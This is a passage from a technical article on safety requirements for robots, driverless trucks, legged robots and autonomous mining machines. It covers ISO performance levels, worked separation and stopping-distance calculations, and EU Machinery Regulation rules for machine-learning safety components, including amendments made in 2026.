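| Serious | Seldom or brief | Possibly | c |
| Serious | Seldom or brief | Hardly | d |
| Serious | Frequent or long | Possibly | d |
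| Serious | Frequent or long | Hardly | e |

Designers may credit measures from the earlier step. If they make a robot too weak to seriously injure anyone, the required performance level (PL) can fall from PL d to PL b.

None of the three questions concerns what the function does. Suppose a robot arm needs PL d, which allows less than one dangerous failure in a million hours. If the designer chooses a stop, the sensor, the logic and the power switch must together meet that limit. Everything needed for a function that slows the arm or moves it aside must together meet the same limit, because a person is just as exposed to the robot when that function fails as when a stop fails. Extra parts make the limit harder to meet. If each part fails dangerously twice in ten million hours and any one failure disables the function, three parts together reach PL d, but five just miss it.

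The earlier ship calculation showed that a more effective function can prevent more accidents even if it fails more often. ISO 13849 provides no way to weigh effectiveness against failure rate, which is a drawback when stopping works badly. It also prevents a designer's optimistic estimate of effectiveness from lowering the requirement for the equipment.

### A robot that slows as a person approaches

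Speed and separation monitoring is an established function that can slow a robot arm as well as stop it. Sensors measure the distance between the arm and a person. The robot slows as the person comes closer and stops if the distance becomes too short for its current speed. ISO/TS 15066, a specification for robots that share a workspace with people, set out how to calculate this minimum distance. According to the trade outlet The Robot Report, the 2025 revision of ISO 10218, the main safety standard for industrial robots, incorporated requirements from that specification.

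The robot has to keep at least this distance:

S = v_h × (t_r + t_s) + v_r × t_r + d_s + C + Z

Here v_h is the person's speed towards the robot and v_r is the robot's speed towards the person. The reaction time t_r runs from the moment the person crosses the limit until the robot starts to brake. The robot brakes for a time t_s and travels a distance d_s while braking. C allows for a hand or arm that reaches forward before the sensor detects it, and Z covers errors in the measured positions of the person and the robot.

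Designers commonly assume a walking speed of 1.6 metres per second. Suppose that the robot reacts in 0.1 seconds, brakes at 2.5 metres per second squared, and needs 0.3 metres for C and Z together. The distances in metres are then:

| Robot speed | Person's movement | Robot's movement before braking | Braking distance | C and Z | Separation needed |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1.0 m/s | 0.80 | 0.10 | 0.20 | 0.30 | 1.40 |
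| 0.25 m/s | 0.32 | 0.03 | 0.01 | 0.30 | 0.66 |

If a person stands one metre away, a robot that can only run at full speed or stop has to stand still, while one with the richer function may keep working at up to about 0.6 metres per second. If the person walks straight towards the latter, it must start braking when the gap is about 1.6 metres to slow to 0.25 metres per second by the time the gap reaches 0.66 metres.

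Both designs should stop the robot before contact, so the more complex function mainly increases production time. It may even add risk, because the robot moves while people are close to it and relies on its sensors for more of the day. An analyst has no reason to credit it with more protection than a correctly placed stop.

The calculation also shows that the function can be ineffective even when the sensors and brakes work perfectly. If someone runs at 3 metres per second, the robot at full speed needs 2.1 metres instead of 1.4, and it may still be moving when they collide. Designers deal with this by choosing the assumed speed, the sensor positions and the allowances correctly, which is separate from reaching the PL.

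### The dependability ISO 10218 has required since 2025

KEBA's *The new robotics standard ISO 10218*, an interview from a maker of robot controls, reports that until 2025 the standard required PL d in a category 3 architecture for nearly every safety function of a robot. Category 3 means that a single fault must not disable the safety function, which usually requires two channels.

The 2025 edition largely drops the blanket rule and treats the functions separately. Machine Design's *Warning! Explicit Content* counts more than 20 required safety functions, up from only a few in the 2011 edition, and says that every robot manufacturer has gaps to close. IBF Solutions, which sells software for European machine compliance, reports that an annex to Part 2 of the standard lists almost all conceivable safety functions of a robot application and assigns a performance level to each.

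Sources disagree on whether these levels are binding. IBF calls the annex informative (guidance), while the component maker IDEC lists an annex on safety function performance as normative (a requirement). An integrator, the company that builds a robot into a production line, should check the standard itself before claiming a lower level. If a robot can cause serious injury and people are often nearby but can usually step back, the ISO 13849 risk graph gives PL d for speed and separation monitoring, which is the level the old rule prescribed.

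The new edition also sorts robots into classes, and ANSI, the American standards institute, says the classification serves the functional safety requirements. Taczała, a product manager at Mitsubishi Electric, gives the limits for Class I as a mass of 10 kilograms, a force of 50 newtons and a speed of 250 millimetres per second. Robots above these limits belong to Class II. The classes depend on how much harm the robot could do, so better software for avoiding people does not move a large, fast arm into Class I.

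### A mobile robot that steers around a person

A mobile robot in a warehouse can brake for a person or drive around them. Braking requires it only to detect that something is in its path, while driving around the person also requires free space to the side and a forecast of where the person will go next. Adler and Klaes describe this problem for a robot in a work yard.

ISO 3691-4, the standard for driverless industrial trucks, protects people by requiring the truck to detect them and stop, with PL d for the detection. Most trucks use a laser scanner that monitors a protective field ahead. Testers check detection with plain cylinders, an upright one for a leg and a thicker one for a person lying on the floor. Designers match the field's length to the truck's speed. For example, a truck that travels at 1.5 metres per second, reacts in 0.2 seconds and brakes at 1.5 metres per second squared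 needs 1.05 metres to stop, plus a margin.

The truck may still steer around people as part of ordinary driving. If its route software turns the truck early enough, nobody enters the protective field and the scanner does not have to stop it. Suppose this cuts stops from ten an hour to one every two hours. The workers are probably safer and the warehouse moves more goods, but the scanner still has to reach PL d, because PL d limits dangerous failures per hour, regardless of how often the scanner has to act.

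If a designer lowers the scanner's requirement from PL d to PL c by arguing that the steering reduces people's exposure, the steering is a safety function. It needs its own required performance level and evidence that it turns the right way. Without these, the designer would be crediting route software that nobody has developed to any performance level.

The European Union's Machinery Regulation leaves some room for such a function. Autonomous mobile machinery must work in an enclosed zone, carry devices that detect people, domestic animals and other obstacles, or do both if the risk assessment calls for it. The regulation does not prescribe what the machine does after detecting someone, but it does require that a failure of the steering system not affect the machine's safety. A truck that relies on steering to avoid a person therefore needs another way to protect that person if the steering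 fails, and at warehouse speeds this will nearly always be a stop.

Under similarly cautious rules, a person who supervises an autonomous machine remotely may only stop it, start it, or move it to a safe position and a safe state. The machine's own control system must still perform the safety functions when the supervisor gives an order. A remote order to pull aside can therefore be useful, but it does not replace on-board detection.

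In most warehouses, giving no credit for steering reduces safety only slightly, because a slow truck can stop in about a metre. The case for crediting steering is stronger where a stationary truck is itself a hazard, for example in the path of forklifts with human drivers. The designer would then have to compare the risks of stopping and steering, as with the stop in a motorway lane, but could often solve the problem more cheaply by rerouting the truck.

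### Robots that fall when the power is cut

An emergency stop that cuts the power makes a press safe, but it makes a two-legged robot fall, because the robot stays upright only while its motors keep correcting its balance. The falling robot can hit anyone who is closer than its own height.

Under the Machinery Regulation, an interruption of the power supply must not lead to a hazardous situation, and no moving part may fall. An emergency stop must end the dangerous process as quickly as possible without creating additional risks. Machines do not need an emergency stop device if it would not lessen the risk. The regulation also permits an operational stop that leaves the power on if the machine monitors and maintains the stopped condition.

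Designers can use such a powered stop to keep the robot standing still, or to make it crouch before the power goes off. Both actions depend on the motors, the joint sensors and the balance software. Balance control therefore becomes a safety function, because people are in danger as soon as it fails.

Suppose that a robot loses its balance once in 1,000 hours. That is a thousand times the highest rate that PL d allows. If a person is within reach only one per cent of the time, reducing the rate to reflect this would count exposure twice, because the risk graph that produced PL d already includes it. Even the reduced rate, one dangerous fall in 100,000 hours, would be ten times the limit.

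The designer can avoid crediting the balance control by keeping people out of range. If the robot is 1.7 metres tall, needs 0.2 seconds to react and takes two seconds to crouch, a person walking at 1.6 metres per second covers 3.5 metres before it finishes. With the robot's height added, a scanner would have to trigger the crouch when the person is about 5.2 metres away. The robot would then hit nobody if it toppled while crouching. This requires a large empty space around the robot, but manufacturers want to sell such robots for work among people.

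ISO 25785-1 is meant to cover industrial mobile robots with actively controlled stability, meaning robots on legs, wheels or other supports that would tip over without constant correction. In 2025 the standard was still a working draft. Manufacturers cannot claim conformity with a draft, so they have to build the safety argument from the general machinery standards and their own tests.

### What the standards ask of autonomous mining machines

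An autonomous haul truck carrying ore may share roads with graders, water carts and light vehicles. ISO 17757 covers the safety of both the machine and the system around it. The New South Wales Resources Regulator's *Autonomous Mobile Mining Plant* (2020) quotes the standard's definitions. In autonomous mode, a machine performs all the safety-critical and mining functions of its defined operation without an operator's interaction. An autonomous operating zone is the area where machines may run in this mode, and a perception system consists of sensors that detect, locate and recognise features of interest.

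ISO 17757 calls for manufacturers and mines to assess the risks of positioning, perception, navigation and communication, and to provide ways of stopping the machines. It therefore covers more than the control circuit of one truck, since a truck with excellent brakes may still be dangerous if its map is out of date.

ISO 19014, which covers functional safety for earth-moving machinery, has its own method for determining how much risk a control system must reduce, and expresses the result as a required machine performance level. On a crewed truck, analysts can consider whether the driver would notice a fault and use another control. They can't count on this when the cab is empty, much as they can't count on controllability in a driverless car. Both standards set requirements, but neither assigns a fixed risk reduction factor to an obstacle detector or an evasive manoeuvre.

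A safety level for the electronics does not establish that a machine can stop in time. Suppose a truck drives at 40 km/h, reacts in one second and brakes at 2 metres per second squared on a dry road. It stops in 42 metres. If rain halves the braking, it needs 73 metres, so a detector with a range of 60 metres is adequate only on the dry road, even when every component works correctly. The Machinery Regulation requires self-propelled machines to slow down and stop safely under all the speeds, loads, slopes and ground conditions allowed for. In this example, the mine could meet that requirement by reducing the speed in rain to 36 km/h, which shortens the stopping distance to 60 metres.

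The speed limit is much easier to justify than an evasive turn. A turn could in principle help when the road is too slippery for the truck to stop, but turning also needs grip, and the truck may meet oncoming traffic or the edge of the road.

### Mining guidance and the missing numbers

The Global Mining Guidelines Group's *Guideline for Applying System Safety in Mining* (2023) comes from a network of mining companies, equipment makers and regulators. It says existing functional safety standards are "not suited" to the design questions raised by new and complex systems such as obstacle detection. It instead recommends assessing the whole system in a particular environment and application.

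The guideline still calls for a risk reduction figure. The specification of a safety function, such as obstruction detection or collision avoidance, should describe the function and the expected level of risk reduction, and each requirement should be measurable and testable. A LOPA is one possible result of this step. But the chapters on safety requirements and operation give no number for the mine to use, either for the autonomy system or for a separate stop.

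The guideline excludes machine learning and "non-deterministic" elements, which it describes as decisions derived from sensors and processing algorithms. A modern obstacle detector may well consist of little else. A mine operator can therefore follow the guideline carefully and still have to do the hardest part of the justification alone, which is working out how often the detector misses a person.

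The guideline is more helpful about evidence from service. It recommends that the system record demands on its safeguards automatically rather than rely on incident reports. The mine should use these records to check the assumptions in its hazard log, the running list of hazards and safeguards. If the analyst assumed that trucks would brake for an unexpected vehicle once a month and the system records one such event a day, the assumed accident frequency is too low by a factor of about 30.

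The NSW Resources Regulator says mines should assume that unintended contact between a freely steering autonomous machine and a person could kill one person, or several if the machine reaches a group. It also rejects any increase in risk to workers, whatever the reason for introducing the machines. It warns that even without drivers, people still enter the zone where the machines operate to inspect, repair and maintain roads.

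Its list of matters for the risk assessment names three items separately:

- the integrity of the autonomous control system and its safety functions
- the perception systems that detect people, machines and obstacles
- the autonomous stop systems

This division is useful because a perception failure can defeat an autonomous stop that otherwise works. The regulator wants mines to identify critical controls, whose failure would significantly increase the risk despite the other controls, and to apply functional safety to the engineered ones. It also wants mines to verify routinely that the critical controls work. The guideline assigns no risk reduction factor to any of the three items and does not say that an autonomy function may receive more credit than a stop. DNV's ship method, by contrast, would let a PL d emergency stop count as two levels.

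A mine that wants to use numerical credits therefore has to supply the numbers itself and look for shared causes of failure. Suppose that a light vehicle enters a haul road after its position transmitter has failed. The traffic software cannot locate the vehicle, so it earns no credit in this scenario. The truck's own sensors may still detect the vehicle, and a worker who notices the danger may press a remote stop. However, both safeguards use the same brakes, and heavy dust could hide the vehicle from both the sensors and the worker. The mine might be able to defend only a factor of 10 for the truck's sensors and no credit for the rest, compared with a total of 1,000 if all three safeguards were credited with a factor of 10 each. Even the single factor of 10 would require 29 representative encounters without a failure.

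Official incident records alone are not enough to calculate a safeguard's success rate. Mines in New South Wales must notify the regulator of collisions, failures to stop, and any loss of control of an autonomous earth-moving machine, including failed braking or steering. These reports count failures, but the calculation also requires the number of times the safeguard worked, which only the kind of automatic log that the Global Mining Guidelines Group recommends can provide.

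### Self-evolving safety functions in European law

The Machinery Regulation replaces the 2006 Machinery Directive on 20 January 2027. It covers industrial robots, driverless trucks and much mining equipment, but not seagoing ships, aircraft or ordinary road vehicles, which have their own rules. Machines already placed on the market under the old directive may stay there.

Manufacturers assess the conformity of most machines themselves, but the regulation makes third-party assessment compulsory for six categories, as the European Parliament's *Regulation on machinery products* explains. These include safety components that use machine learning to perform a safety function and whose behaviour is at least partly "self-evolving", and machines with such systems built in. A notified body, an independent organisation designated by a member state, must carry out the assessment. It can examine a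 sample of the product, approve the manufacturer's full quality system, or verify each unit. If a machine has such a system built in, only that system needs third-party assessment.

Conventional devices for detecting people are on a different list. Their manufacturers may do the assessment themselves if they follow harmonised standards that cover all the relevant requirements. A maker of laser scanners can therefore have an easier route than a maker of learned camera detectors, even if the camera recognises more people. A category with a serious potential risk belongs on the stricter list if, for example, suitable standards are lacking or the methods for assessing its risks are uncertain. Learned detectors meet both criteria while the AI functional-safety standards remain unfinished.

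The regulation does not define "self-evolving", so it is unclear whether the term covers a detector that is trained, frozen and installed unchanged in every machine, as many developers do. Cristal Standards (2025), a compliance consultancy, reads the term as covering behaviour learned during training as well as learning in service. That reading fits the purpose of the rule, since a frozen network is no easier to inspect than one that keeps learning. But other passages refer to a machine's learning phase and to the intended evolution of its behaviour after sale, which fits a system that keeps changing. A manufacturer with a frozen model should get an answer from the authorities before deciding to do without a notified body.

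The technical requirements restrict what a learned function may do. The manufacturer must set the limits of each safety function in the risk assessment, and the machine may not change its own settings or rules if this could cause a hazardous situation. A self-evolving control system must not take the machine beyond its defined task and movement space, so a robot may not avoid one person by driving into an unassessed area. The control system must also record data on the decisions of its safety software, and the data must be kept for a year. None of these requirements sets a credit for the function, and a certificate from a notified body shows that the product meets the legal requirements but not what share of accidents it prevents.

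### Amendments up to December 2026

IBF Solutions' *Amendments for the new Machinery Regulation (EU) 2023/1230* lists the changes to the regulation since its publication. A correction in July 2023 moved the starting date from 14 to 20 January 2027. An amendment in 2024 added emergency procedures for products needed in a crisis.

The latest change matters more for autonomy functions. The European Union's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026), in force since 27 July 2026, exempts machinery from the direct application of most of the AI Act, the EU's general law on artificial intelligence. Instead, the European Commission must add requirements for high-risk AI to the Machinery Regulation. These must reflect the AI Act's main requirements for such systems, including quality management, monitoring after sale and the reporting of serious incidents, and must apply by 2 August 2028. The Northern Ireland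 Assembly confirms in a note on the amendment that the Machinery Regulation itself still starts to apply on 20 January 2027.

A learned safety function sold in the spring of 2027 may therefore need a notified body before the AI-specific requirements exist. In the meantime, once the EU has recognised standards written for the AI Act, manufacturers can follow them and be legally presumed to meet the corresponding machinery requirements. An article in Social Europe criticises the removal of machinery from the AI Act, arguing that workers can be seriously injured or killed if AI that protects them fails. The concern is reasonable, but keeping machinery under the act would not have brought the requirements forward, because the same amendment postponed the act's own rules for AI in regulated products to 2 August 2028. Whether workers lose protection depends on the requirements the Commission writes.

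The revised robot standard, ISO 10218:2025, also has to be carried over from the old directive to its replacement. IBF reports that the EU listed both parts as harmonised standards on 7 September 2026, but under the old directive, which applies only until 20 January 2027.
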